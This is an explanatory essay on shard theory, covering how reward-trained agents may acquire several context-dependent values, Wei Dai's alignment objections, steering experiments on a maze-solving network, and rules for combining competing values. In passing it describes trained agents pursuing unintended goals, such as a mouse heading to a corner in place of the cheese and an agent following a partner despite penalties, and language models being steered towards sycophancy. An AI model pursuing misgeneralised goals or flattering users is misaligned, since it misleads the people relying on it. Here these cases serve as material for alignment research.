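# Learned value fragments in agents: how they conflict, merge and become stable

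## What a learned value fragment is and which questions it raises

Shard theory is a hypothesis about what values are and how a learning mind comes to have them. It holds that people, and AI systems that learned through reward, have many learned influences on their choices rather than one goal that determines them all. Each influence, called a shard, grew out of similar past experiences and is active only in some situations. A fondness for juice or loyalty to an old friend could be a shard.

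Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed the idea and its consequences for artificial intelligence in *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner wrote the central post, *The shard theory of human values*. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose summary in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) uses the example of a friend's smile. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre becomes active. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts come more readily the next time.

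The theory matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values its makers intend. If training produces a single goal, that goal is either right or wrong, but if it produces many shards, the makers may get some right and others wrong. How well the system is aligned then depends a good deal on how the shards interact after they form.

### From a reflex to a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. In their account, the genome supplies only a few reflexes, circuits that produce reward when, for example, sugar touches the tongue, and a rule for learning from that reward, so the baby has to learn everything else.

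At first its arms move more or less at random. Eventually a hand closes on the pouch and some juice reaches the mouth. The reward circuits fire, and the brain strengthens the computations that were running just beforehand. This strengthening of the computations that led to reward is called reinforcement. A small example is a commuter who once found an empty seat in the last carriage and drifts towards that carriage the next morning without thinking about it.

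The brain can't tell exactly which computations deserve credit for a reward. In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (August 2022), David Udell guesses that it strengthens everything that ran during the last thirty seconds, except what was already running before then. Udell calls this rule sloppy, but simple circuits could plausibly carry it out. If the baby's foot twitches while it reaches for the pouch, both the twitch and the reach are strengthened. But the twitch doesn't help bring juice the next time, so only the reach is strengthened consistently. After enough pouches, the baby has a dependable reflex to grab juice when it sees it.

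Other behaviour then builds on the reflex. As *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells it, the baby learns to grab at the pouch, move around until it finds the pouch, and model where the pouch might be. Udell describes a similar chain with a lollipop. Crying brings the lollipop close enough to see, seeing it triggers reaching, and the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching.

Meanwhile the baby is acquiring a world model, the learned machinery for predicting what will happen. An adult uses one to find the light switch in a dark hallway at home. Udell thinks that reward comes too seldom to build a world model alone, and that the brain also trains itself by predicting its own sensory input, such as what lies at the edge of vision, and correcting the errors. Once the world model can represent juice that is out of sight, the circuits that used to respond to a visible pouch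 can respond to a predicted one, so a closed fridge door may now activate them.

By this stage the baby has a juice shard. When the baby considers what to do next, the shard raises the chance of plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and it may lower the chance of plans that don't. Pope and Turner call this bidding, though simple shards, at least, don't strategize as the word suggests. LawrenceC, in a December 2022 distillation of the theory, explains bidding as a habit. If calling up a memory of juice has tended to produce plans that include juice, reinforcement will have made the shard good at calling up that memory at the right moment. There is no reason to expect the shard to draw attention to a nearby juice pouch if it has never done so before.

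How strongly a shard is active depends on its context, meaning the inputs it receives from the rest of the mind, including thoughts as well as sights and smells. Someone who never wants popcorn at home may want it in a cinema foyer, and may want it just as much while vividly remembering the foyer. Udell points out that shards can either share the circuits that recognise things, and so use one world model, or have separate circuits. A shard with its own recognition circuits would have its own world model, which would guide behaviour only while the shard was active.

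Proponents do not quite agree on how sophisticated a shard can be. LawrenceC holds that shards by default do no planning or search of their own. Udell holds that this is true of small shards, but that the large ones in an adult can become capable enough to be usefully modeled as players in a negotiation. The difference matters because it is easier to imagine shards reaching a settlement if they can negotiate than if they are only reflexes.

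### Why juice and not reward

In Pope and Turner's account, reward is an event that changes whatever computations the brain is running at the time. In the baby's case, these were detecting a pouch and moving towards it. The process doesn't add a desire for reward to them, so Pope and Turner reject the view that the baby really wants reward and juice is only the means. As Udell notes, a shard can respond only to things that the network already represents, and a newborn hardly has a concept of its own reward circuits. So when the grown child weighs up plans, the juice shard responds to predicted juice, and doesn't respond to a plan that would fire the reward circuits without any juice.

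Udell uses heroin as an example. Most people avoid it even though they know it would activate their reward circuitry very strongly. This is puzzling if people want reward itself, but it makes sense if they care about their work and families, because they can foresee that they would neglect both if they became addicted.

LawrenceC is less sure that the point carries over to AI systems, because training selects for systems that collect more reward. As the training tasks grow more varied, fewer stand-ins for reward work across all of them (a pure juice-seeker does badly wherever there is no juice), and a system that aims at some representation of reward itself gains an advantage. A defender of the theory, apparently Turner, replied in the discussion below LawrenceC's post that training can reinforce only what a system has done. For example, if AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft,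 could earn a million points by triggering a glitch with one exact sequence of 300 actions, a reward maximiser would do it. But AlphaStar would almost never stumble on that sequence in a real training run, so training wouldn't reinforce it.

I find... no reader should take this reply as a proof, and its author did not offer it as one.

The same commenter gave a roughly 2 to 5 per cent chance that trained agents end up basing their decisions mainly on some close correlate of reward, but about a 60 per cent chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. The commenter thought that people do too. So "juice, not reward" is best read as a claim about what mostly drives choices.

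Udell also admits that the theory has no good explanation for how learning improves with age. Older people are better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. Simple reward circuits should not have access to that kind of insight.

### Agents with one scale of value

Much of the writing on AI risk starts from a different picture, the expected utility maximiser. This is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Joe Carlsmith gives the recipe in *On expected utility, part 1* (2022): assign each possible outcome a probability and a number for its value (its utility), multiply the two, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total. In symbols, the agent picks the action $a$ with the largest

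$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes. Take a walker who puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. Staying dry with empty hands is worth 10 to her, staying dry with an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. The umbrella scores 8 and going without it scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she takes the umbrella.

The weight that an agent made of shards gives to things shifts with context. This can make the agent less coherent, meaning that its choices fit less well with one consistent ranking of outcomes. For example, a man who pays to join a gym every January and pays to cancel every March is making incoherent choices, which leave him with less money and no fitter at the end of each year.

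Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), examines an argument that uses such losses to predict how sophisticated AI systems will behave. According to the argument, unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss. Sophisticated systems will probably not be open to that kind of exploitation, because it would interfere with acting competently, so they will probably maximise expected utility. If this is right, a shard-based agent is only a stage on the way to an expected utility maximiser. Turner accepts a version of this conclusion. He expects a wide range of shard-based minds to settle into something like expected utility maximisation, but on a scale of value that is acceptable by the standards of the original shards.

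To get there, an agent has to reflect as well as choose. Reflection means reasoning about its own values and how they work, as a smoker does when she asks herself whether she wants to go on wanting cigarettes. An agent is reflectively stable if it understands its own values, can change them, and chooses to keep them. Most parents come close to this with their love for their children. They would refuse a pill that ended that love, even if taking it would give them more free time.

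Value drift is a change in an agent's values that its present values do not favour. Udell gives the example of a student who turns down an offer from a prestigious law school because she dislikes her own egotistical streak and expects the school to strengthen it, even though a lawyer's salary would have served her other goals. In shard terms, law school would repeatedly reinforce her egotistical shard, and her other shards still have enough influence to steer her away from going.

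### Wei Dai's questions

The questions that organise the rest of this subject come from a forum exchange, in December 2022 at the earliest, between Turner and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI risk. Turner had said that networks with many influences on their decisions seemed to him much easier to align than single-minded maximisers, and much safer for humans. Dai replied that he could see many ways in which a shard-based agent might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. He asked, in substance:

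- How do shards resolve conflicts with one another?
- How do they eventually turn into a reflectively stable agent?
- Suppose one shard is a distorted value, which matches the intended value in familiar situations and departs from it elsewhere. (A child praised for good marks may come to care about marks instead of learning, and nobody notices until there is a chance to cheat.) If pursuing that value to the utmost would be catastrophic, how does it get fixed before the agent becomes reflectively stable?
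- Suppose instead that the agent never ends up maximising anything. Why would that not itself be a form of catastrophe?
- What prevents the agent from spending astronomical amounts of resources on shard values that are not human values?
- What stops it from latching onto bad moral or philosophical ideas and doing terrible things because of them?

On the question about waste, Udell and Dai disagree about what counts as success, and they could do so even if they agreed on every prediction. Udell is encouraged by the thought that human-friendly shards might make up even a small fraction of an AI system's eventual priorities, because a small fraction of everything within reach is still a great deal. Dai had listed almost the same outcome, human values getting a small share of the universe, as one possible form of existential catastrophe.

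Dai also suspected, more generally, that concrete alignment proposals tend to look doomed because people can see how they would break. Newer proposals may look better only because they are vaguer or because fewer people have tried to break them. He did not want to discourage work on shard theory, but he thought it was too early to drop everything else for it.

Turner called these great points. He said he was waiting for the day he might hit "an obvious shard theory landmine" and wanted to be ready to recognise it. He added that he had never meant to tell others to abandon their own approaches. His reply did not answer the questions, and Dai later remarked that he had not seen shard theory researchers address many of them.

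After the evidence for separate values, the section on single choices covers Dai's question about conflict. The sections on broader values, bargaining and reflection cover reflective stability and bad philosophical ideas. The sections on resistance to change and on correction cover distorted values. The section on agents that maximise nothing covers the last two worries, waste and catastrophe without maximising.

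## Evidence that people and networks hold several separate values

Wei Dai's questions only arise if agents have several values. So far, the baby with the juice pouch is a story about how an agent could come to have them. For the story to be true of an agent, the influences on its choices must be separable, so that one can weaken while the others stay the same. Each influence must also depend on context and come from past reinforcement, so that someone who knew the agent's history could guess which situations would activate it.

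Context dependence is the easiest of these to find and the weakest evidence for separate values. A chess player may attack when ahead and defend when behind, but her only goal in both cases is to win. Separability is much harder to show, and most of the disagreement is about it.

### One circuit or many

In a neural network, a shard would presumably be a part that is only loosely connected to the rest and promotes behaviour that was rewarded in the past. But training need not produce such parts. Each reward might instead adjust the whole network slightly, making some actions more likely and others less, until the network is one tightly coupled circuit. No separate part of it would then be the juice shard, even if the network behaved as though it had one.

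A network might also fall in between, with several separate ways of interpreting a situation but only one procedure for acting on them. Those separate parts would then be more like perceptions than values.

Watching behaviour can't settle which of these is right, so researchers have to change the network itself. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might seek out both dirt and its charger. If the two tendencies are separate, an engineer should be able to remove the dirt-seeking without making the robot any worse at reaching its charger. If a single circuit produces both, the same change should also disrupt the trips to the charger.

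Work on other kinds of network gives hints both for and against separate parts. In networks that recognise images, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and the parts overlap heavily. In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, researchers have isolated some fairly independent circuits, such as one that continues a repeated sequence. But these networks mostly learned by prediction or from labelled examples, whereas shard theory is about learning from reward.

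### Context, habit and inheritance in people

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s are a well-known example of context changing what people do. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, who was an actor and received none. When the actor sat in another room and only pounded on the wall, 65 per cent of the volunteers went on to the highest voltage. When they could also hear his voice, 62.5 per cent did. The figure fell to 40 per cent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 per cent when the volunteers had to press his hand onto the shock plate.

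In shard terms, the sight and touch of a suffering man activated a concern for him that a thump on the wall did not. But each figure comes from only 40 volunteers. Gina Perry, who went through the archives for her book *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), also found that many of them had doubted the shocks were real. Sitting next to the actor may have changed what the volunteers believed as well as how much they cared. The experiments also don't show whether the concern came from past reinforcement.

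The link with reinforcement is clearer in studies of conditioning. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, a 2024 post by ErisApprentice, compares shards with the habits of Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which began to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them. The footsteps had accompanied food in the past, so the sound alone triggered the response. ErisApprentice thinks shard theory's emphasis on context fits this kind of learning well.

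The same post argues that shard theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make learning in the brain less local than the theory implies. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book about farming may start refusing meat at barbecues, on aeroplanes and at her grandmother's table, all in the same week, even though nothing has rewarded her for refusing it in any of those places. In the comments, ErisApprentice suggests that shard theory is right about very basic systems that learn from reward, and wonders whether such systems could develop higher-level goals that influence everything beneath them.

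A defender of shard theory could say that the vegetarian has a new shard, which becomes active whenever she thinks about food. This seems possible, since thoughts count as context. But the more situations a shard is active in, the harder it is to distinguish from an ordinary goal, and if anything can be called a shard, the theory doesn't predict much.

A different objection comes from behaviour genetics. Pope and Turner attribute almost everything except crude reward circuitry to learning, yet people's values are partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain part of the variation between people. In a 2015 meta-analysis of fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, Tinca Polderman and colleagues found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Estimates for political values are around 40 per cent. Critics add that if genes only set up a few reflexes before experience takes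 over, heritability should fall as people grow up. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

Shard theory's developers replied that they had never meant to defend a blank slate. One of them guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, values included. In their view, the theory limits how genes can influence values but not how much they do. The concept of death, for example, forms in a different set of neurons in each person, so the genome can't specify which neurons to connect to fear. Genes have to work indirectly, for instance by making some experiences more rewarding than others.

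The critics found this unconvincing because the genome only has to build brains that reliably come to fear death in normal surroundings, just as it builds hands without any gene that contains a picture of a hand. It doesn't have to locate a concept in an adult brain. I think this is right, but the objection is weaker than it looks, since Pope and Turner could accept it and still ask how the genome builds such brains.

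Shard theory is also consistent with political opinions becoming more heritable with age. A child might be born with reward circuitry that makes order and hierarchy feel especially good, but she may show no sign of this if she grows up in a home where nobody praises either. As an adult, she meets more people and ideas and chooses among them, so the inherited difference has more chances to affect what she believes. Heritability would then rise with age even if people learned all of their political opinions.

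The twin studies rule out a version of the theory in which everyone starts with the same reward circuitry and only upbringing differs. They don't show whether values are separate. Heritability measures the sources of differences between people, and genes could make two people differ whether each had one value or five hundred.

Pope also conceded, in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, that the genome specifies how the cortex is organised at birth, but said that this organisation contains little information about behaviour. He then said that a person's values lie partly in how she ranks plans and partly in which plans occur to her at all. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. If some of our values are built into our imagination, removing one value without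 disturbing anything else may be difficult even in principle.

### The mouse and the cheese

Researchers can try to switch off one value in a neural network and observe the effect on the others, which they cannot do with a human volunteer. The most detailed attempt began with a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to solve mazes as part of their work on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that its makers did not intend.

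In another of their experiments, the agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video-game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Rohin Shah and colleagues gave further examples in 2022, including an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was repeatedly penalised.

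The maze network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. It has 3.5 million parameters. Its input is a small image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier moves.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, moved the cheese to other places in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, where cheese used to be. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at a fork, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting the cheese would have been right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome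 correctly in 82.4 per cent of cases, which suggests that the choice depends on the maze and isn't just chance.

The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner improved the model's accuracy most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. In a forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe a maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese close to the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further away from the corner. Shard theory would predict this, because all the reinforcement for getting cheese happened near that corner. The effect was also in the same direction in all thirteen networks they compared, each trained with a different-sized block for the cheese.

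Before the project began, Turner had also hoped to find that the mouse's behavior depended on its straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring walls. A mouse that cared only about getting its reward sooner would respond to the number of steps instead. The researchers found that straight-line distance did matter, even after they allowed for the number of steps, and they took this as support for shard theory. The support is rather weak, because leaving that distance out lowered prediction accuracy by only 0.7 of a percentage point. Including it didn't help in some analyses of a second set of mazes, and among the thirteen networks the effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

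Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, some of which would not have earned the maximum reward alone. In training, the cheese could be on any of 25 squares, so a mouse that stopped in the corner would usually have missed it. This contradicts the explanation people often give, that a network like this one learned "go to the corner" because that goal earned full reward in training. A reader replied that hardly anyone believes training selects so strictly for reward, which seems fair, but the example still counts against the simplest version of the view that training selects for reward.

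### Changing the mouse's mind

All of this could still come from one tightly coupled circuit. To look for separate parts, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Inspecting them by eye, the researchers found 11 channels with high numbers wherever the cheese was.

They then replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a different maze. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in different places. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, although they seem to carry a little other information too.

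The results were less striking over whole mazes, where the swap changed the mouse's move probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese was somewhere else and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. The researchers had expected a bigger gap. But most squares in a maze offer no real choice, so a small average can hide a large change at the one square where the mouse has one.

The best-known result came from changing a single number. The layer contains 32,768 of them, and when the researchers set one number in channel 55 to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. How often is harder to say, because the paper does not give a success rate. It gives a score for the direct route to each square,

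$$P = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $p_1$ to $p_t$ are the probabilities that the mouse makes the right move at each one. The score is therefore a kind of average probability per step. In mazes of thirteen by thirteen squares it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

The mouse follows a route less reliably than these numbers suggest. If a ten-step route scores 0.695, the mouse will walk it without a wrong move less than 3 per cent of the time, although it may still arrive after some wandering. In the comments below the forum post, one of the researchers guessed success rates of about 50 per cent for the top left of the largest mazes and 14 per cent for the bottom right, but nobody had measured them. Steering was harder in larger mazes and for squares far from the usual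 path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

They also tried a cruder method. They recorded the layer's numbers with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved made it much less likely to take the path to the cheese. As a check, they added random numbers of a similar size instead, which made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect wasn't simply the result of damage.

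The researchers made a similar vector by opening a path further into the top-right corner and recording what changed. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector, they were surprised to get both effects at once. This is the closest anyone came to the test with the robot vacuum cleaner. The two changes would probably interfere in a single tightly coupled circuit. But the evidence for the combination is a handful of pictures, and the researchers say only that the vectors *sometimes* do not interfere.

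### Belief or motive

A reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might only hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief could change the mouse's behaviour without changing what it wants, just as a child stops eating biscuits if someone hides the tin but still likes them.

Several results fit this reading. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse keener on cheese, and one might expect no effect if the mouse could already see the cheese perfectly well. The vector worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Grietzer himself proposed that subtracting the vector mostly blinds the mouse to cheese in one spot. In many mazes the edited mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese were absent, although in a few it did not.

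Turner answered that a motive has to be made of simpler parts that are not themselves motives. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese, which includes channel 55. Grietzer added that different channels seem to start slightly different kinds of cheese-seeking, under slightly different conditions. Turner's definition is reasonable, but changing where an agent thinks something is does not show that one could make the agent want it less, and shard theory is about wanting. Milgram's volunteers raise the same problem, since it is easier both to ignore a person in the next room and to doubt that the person is real.

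The corner vector is slightly better evidence because the corner is a place, not an object that the mouse might fail to see. But the researchers made the vector by changing the shape of the maze, so it could represent an open path as well as an attraction to the corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, looked at a later stage of processing. Many channels in the last layer of this kind correspond to a direction, such as up or left. Following them leads to the cheese when it is in its old region, but often to the top right when it is elsewhere. If the same direction channels serve both destinations, the network may keep its sources of information separate but share the machinery that acts on them. I suspect this in-between possibility is closer to the truth about this network than either of the simpler pictures.

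The researchers also came to think that two shards were too few, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. They had expected a goal for each and had treated other behaviour as an exception.

### From the maze to language models

A language model is very different from a network that moves a mouse through a maze. It is at least thousands of times larger, and it learns to predict text before it receives any rewards. Either one could easily have separate goals while the other did not.

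The values that language models express vary with context. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with the company's Claude models and sorted the values the models expressed into 3,307 kinds. Some, such as transparency, appeared almost everywhere, but others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events.

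This seems to fit what shard theory would predict, but a model with the single aim of giving good advice would behave in much the same way. A doctor talks about diet with one patient and confidentiality with another, and we don't conclude that she has a separate shard for each. Counting the values a model expresses also doesn't show which one the model would act on if they conflicted.

Experiments inside the models are more informative. After the cheese vector worked, Turner proposed that people could change a language model's values in the same way, for example by recording its activity on kind and unkind replies and adding the difference. He had put the chance of quickly changing values this way at 60 per cent, lowered it to 35 when some other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65 a few days later after further results. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used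 a similar method on two open language models. They found directions in the models' internal activity for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and made a model more or less sycophantic by shifting its activity along the matching direction.

So researchers can adjust some value-like traits in language models. This is better evidence than the cheese vector in one way, because a direction for flattery is hard to interpret as a belief about where something is. But steering strongly enough along these directions also made the models worse at unrelated tasks, so the directions are not perfectly separate from the models' other abilities. It is also unclear whether a trait that shows up in every conversation counts as a shard.

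It is also unclear whether these findings will hold as systems become more capable. The reader who raised the question about belief thought that editing an agent's beliefs would stop being a reliable way to control it once it made complicated plans, because nobody could predict what it would do with the altered belief. Turner agreed that such steering was not very practical for highly capable systems, and said he was more interested in learning how motivations are built. A contributor to the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory* accepts that current language models are not maximisers and that the theory describes them fairly well. However, the contributor considers it a better theory of animals than of adult humans, and expects it to fit systems less well as they become more intelligent and reflect more on their own thinking.

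## How competing values settle a single choice

Suppose an agent has several separate shards, and two that are active at once favour different plans. The agent can carry out only one plan at a time, so something has to turn the two sets of preferences into one action. Calling this process "bidding" doesn't specify how the bids combine, and different rules for combining them can pick different actions even when the shards and the situation are the same.

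### Adding up the bids

The simplest rule is addition. Each shard has a score for every available action, positive if the shard makes the action more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Multiply each score by the shard's weight, meaning how strongly the current context activates it, and add up the results. The chance of an action $a$ in a context $c$ is then

$$P(a \mid c) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i w_i(c)\, s_i(a)\right),$$

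where $w_i(c)$ is the weight of shard $i$ in that context and $s_i(a)$ is its score for the action. The exponential turns every total into a positive number, and dividing each of these numbers by their sum gives probabilities. The usual name for this calculation is softmax. Economists use the same formula to predict, for example, whether a commuter will drive or take the bus. Pope and Turner describe bidding in words, so the formula is one way to make their idea precise and they need not accept it.

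A woman comes home hungry on the evening she has promised to help a friend move house. She can stay in and eat dinner (A), buy a sandwich on the way and arrive late (B), or go straight there without eating (C).

| Action | Hunger | Friendship | Total, equal weights | Total, hunger's weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: eat at home | 3 | −2 | 1 | 10 |
| B: sandwich on the way | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C: go without eating | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

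With equal weights, the sandwich has the highest total. Softmax gives it a probability of 66.5 per cent, against 24.5 per cent for going without food and 9 per cent for staying at home. The sandwich is not the highest-scoring option for either shard, so adding their scores can produce a compromise without negotiation, though a compromise that lasts beyond one evening would need more than addition.

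If she has eaten nothing since breakfast, the weight of hunger might rise to 4, and she then stays at home with a probability of about 73 per cent. Her most likely choice changes at a weight of 3, where A and B tie. If the weight is below 0.5, she most likely goes straight to her friend.

### Other rules, other choices

Control could instead go to the shard with the most at stake. Hunger's scores span 3 points and friendship's span 4, so friendship controls the choice and she goes without eating. Mark Humphrys developed a learning version of this rule, called W-learning, in the 1990s. Each module in his agents learned to estimate how much it would lose if another module chose the action, and the module with the highest estimate took control.

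Under a fixed priority, a lower shard matters only when the higher one's scores are tied. If hunger ranks first, the woman eats at home, and would do so even if friendship's score for that were −2,000. This seems wrong for hunger and friendship but sensible for some other pairs of values. For example, a delivery robot should put avoiding pedestrians ahead of arriving on time.

A veto removes any action that some shard scores below a limit. Suppose the friendship shard vetoes any action it scores below −1, which excludes staying at home. At equal weights the veto changes nothing, because buying the sandwich already has the highest total. When hunger's weight is 4, staying at home has the highest total, so with the veto she goes out to buy the sandwich instead.

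Udell's *Shard Theory* describes behaviour that fits more than one of these rules. The student turns down law school while her other shards still have a veto. But a drinker alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. His other shards keep the alcohol shard inactive by steering him away from anything to do with alcohol. Once something reminds him of alcohol, the alcohol shard takes over, which seems more like priority than addition.

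Addition can have the same effect, though. If the sight of a bar raises the alcohol shard's weight from 1 to 50, the other shards' scores will hardly matter. A score of −1,000 likewise works as a veto. So the formula rules out little until something limits how the weights and scores can vary.

The forum post *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* raises this problem with an example about doughnuts. A doughnut in the room might add 5 to a bidder's base bid, or it might multiply the bid by 5. If the bid starts at 2, two doughnuts raise it to 12 in one case and 50 in the other. The second doughnut might also count for less if it is in the next room, because it adds little information about which computations will lead to reward. The post leaves these questions to experiment, along with whether shards have access to one another's plans.

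Addition does make one prediction that sets it apart. Taking the logarithm of the odds between two actions gives

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)} = \sum_i w_i(c)\,\bigl[s_i(A) - s_i(B)\bigr],$$

so each shard shifts these log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the other shards' scores. An experimenter who could weaken two shards separately, and then both together, could check whether the two shifts add up. Mini and colleagues came close to this when they combined the cheese and corner vectors in the maze network, but the check needs measurements as well as pictures.

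### Scores without a common scale

Adding hunger's scores to friendship's assumes that a point of one is worth a point of the other. Raising all of a shard's scores by the same amount has no effect, because the change cancels out when the totals become probabilities, but multiplying them can change the probabilities. If friendship's scores were three times as large, at −6, 3 and 6, going without food would total 6 and the sandwich only 5.

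An obvious remedy is to rescale each shard's scores so that they run from 0 to 1. The sandwich then has the highest total, 1.42, against 1 for each of the other actions. Now suppose the woman could also phone her friend and say she never liked him, which hunger scores at 0 and friendship at −10. This widens friendship's range, so its rescaled scores for the other actions are closer together. The totals become 1.67 for eating at home, 1.58 for the sandwich and 1 for going without food. Adding an option she would never take has changed her choice from the sandwich to eating at home.

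In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (2006), Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to agents whose modules have rewards that can't be compared with one another. No rule for combining such modules' preferences can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so a common scale has to come from something other than those preferences.

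In a trained network, reinforcement might set how much one shard counts against another. When two shards are often active together, the same reward adjusts both according to what the whole agent did, so their relative strength should drift towards something that earns reward. Shards that were never active together have had no such adjustment. For example, a model might learn discretion from questions about medical records and urgency from questions about accidents. When a paramedic first asks it for a stranger's records, its training will not have settled how much discretion counts against urgency.

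Brains seem to have a common scale for at least some choices. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever kind it was. This gives the addition rule some support, but two juices are unusually easy to compare, and it would take much more evidence to show that dinner and a promise to a friend share a scale.

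### When the situation is new

The choice of rule matters most in situations that are new to the agent. Suppose hunger's weight has always been between 0.5 and 3, so the sandwich has always been the woman's most likely choice. Her friends may conclude that she never breaks a promise, or that she likes to keep everyone happy. Either conclusion would explain most of what they have seen. Then she misses two meals, the weight reaches 4 and she stays at home. Someone who tests an AI system only in familiar situations can make the same mistake.

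A new situation may also activate hardly any shards. With every weight at zero, the formula gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. A real system probably wouldn't act at random, because some shard would respond to whatever looked familiar, but it would be hard to predict which one. Udell notes that any common rule an agent's shards might settle on is similarly undetermined outside all of their contexts.

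Bidding also works only on plans that come to mind. If the woman doesn't think of buying a sandwich, she most likely goes without food, even though her hunger and her friendship haven't changed. Pope pointed out on AXRP that people can also keep adjusting a half-formed plan towards what they prefer. The woman might start with a plan to eat at home and revise it into a plan to eat on the way. Her shards would then have settled much of the conflict before she had a list of actions to score.

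### Arbitration by uncertainty

In one neuroscientific account of movement control, brain circuits that generate incompatible actions compete for access to the muscles, and the circuit with the strongest bid at any moment wins. In the best-known model of how the brain arbitrates between ways of choosing, the criterion is instead how reliable each one's estimates are.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for a puzzling result about habits. Rats learn to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training then press the lever less, but rats with a lot of training tend to keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

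In the model, the brain estimates the value of pressing the lever in two ways. A planning system predicts that pressing will lead to food and uses the food's current value. A caching system uses a stored value for pressing, which changes only when pressing turns out better or worse than expected. Each system also tracks the uncertainty of its estimate, and the less uncertain system takes control. Early in training this is the planning system, because it makes better use of a few experiences. After long training, the stored value rests on a great deal of evidence, while planning still introduces errors, so the caching system takes over. In simulations, the model reproduced the difference between the two groups of rats.

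Mazes with movable barriers show why an agent might benefit from both cached values and planning. In simulations for *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, agents that relied on cached values often failed when a barrier blocked the route they had learned, especially if the new route first led away from the goal. Planning agents generally found better routes. But when the layout changed, their map was wrong and they had no cached values to use instead, so they had to explore extensively.

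This is evidence about arbitration, but not quite about conflicts between values. Both systems in Daw, Niv and Dayan's model estimate the same quantity, so it makes sense to ask which estimate is more reliable. Hunger and friendship don't estimate the same thing. The rule could still be applied to them, but it seems to give an odd result. If the woman isn't sure whether her friend still needs help, friendship's scores are uncertain and hunger's aren't, so hunger would decide what she does. A person who was unsure would more likely ring and ask, but neither this rule nor simple addition would lead to that unless ringing is already one of the options.

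### One module for each need

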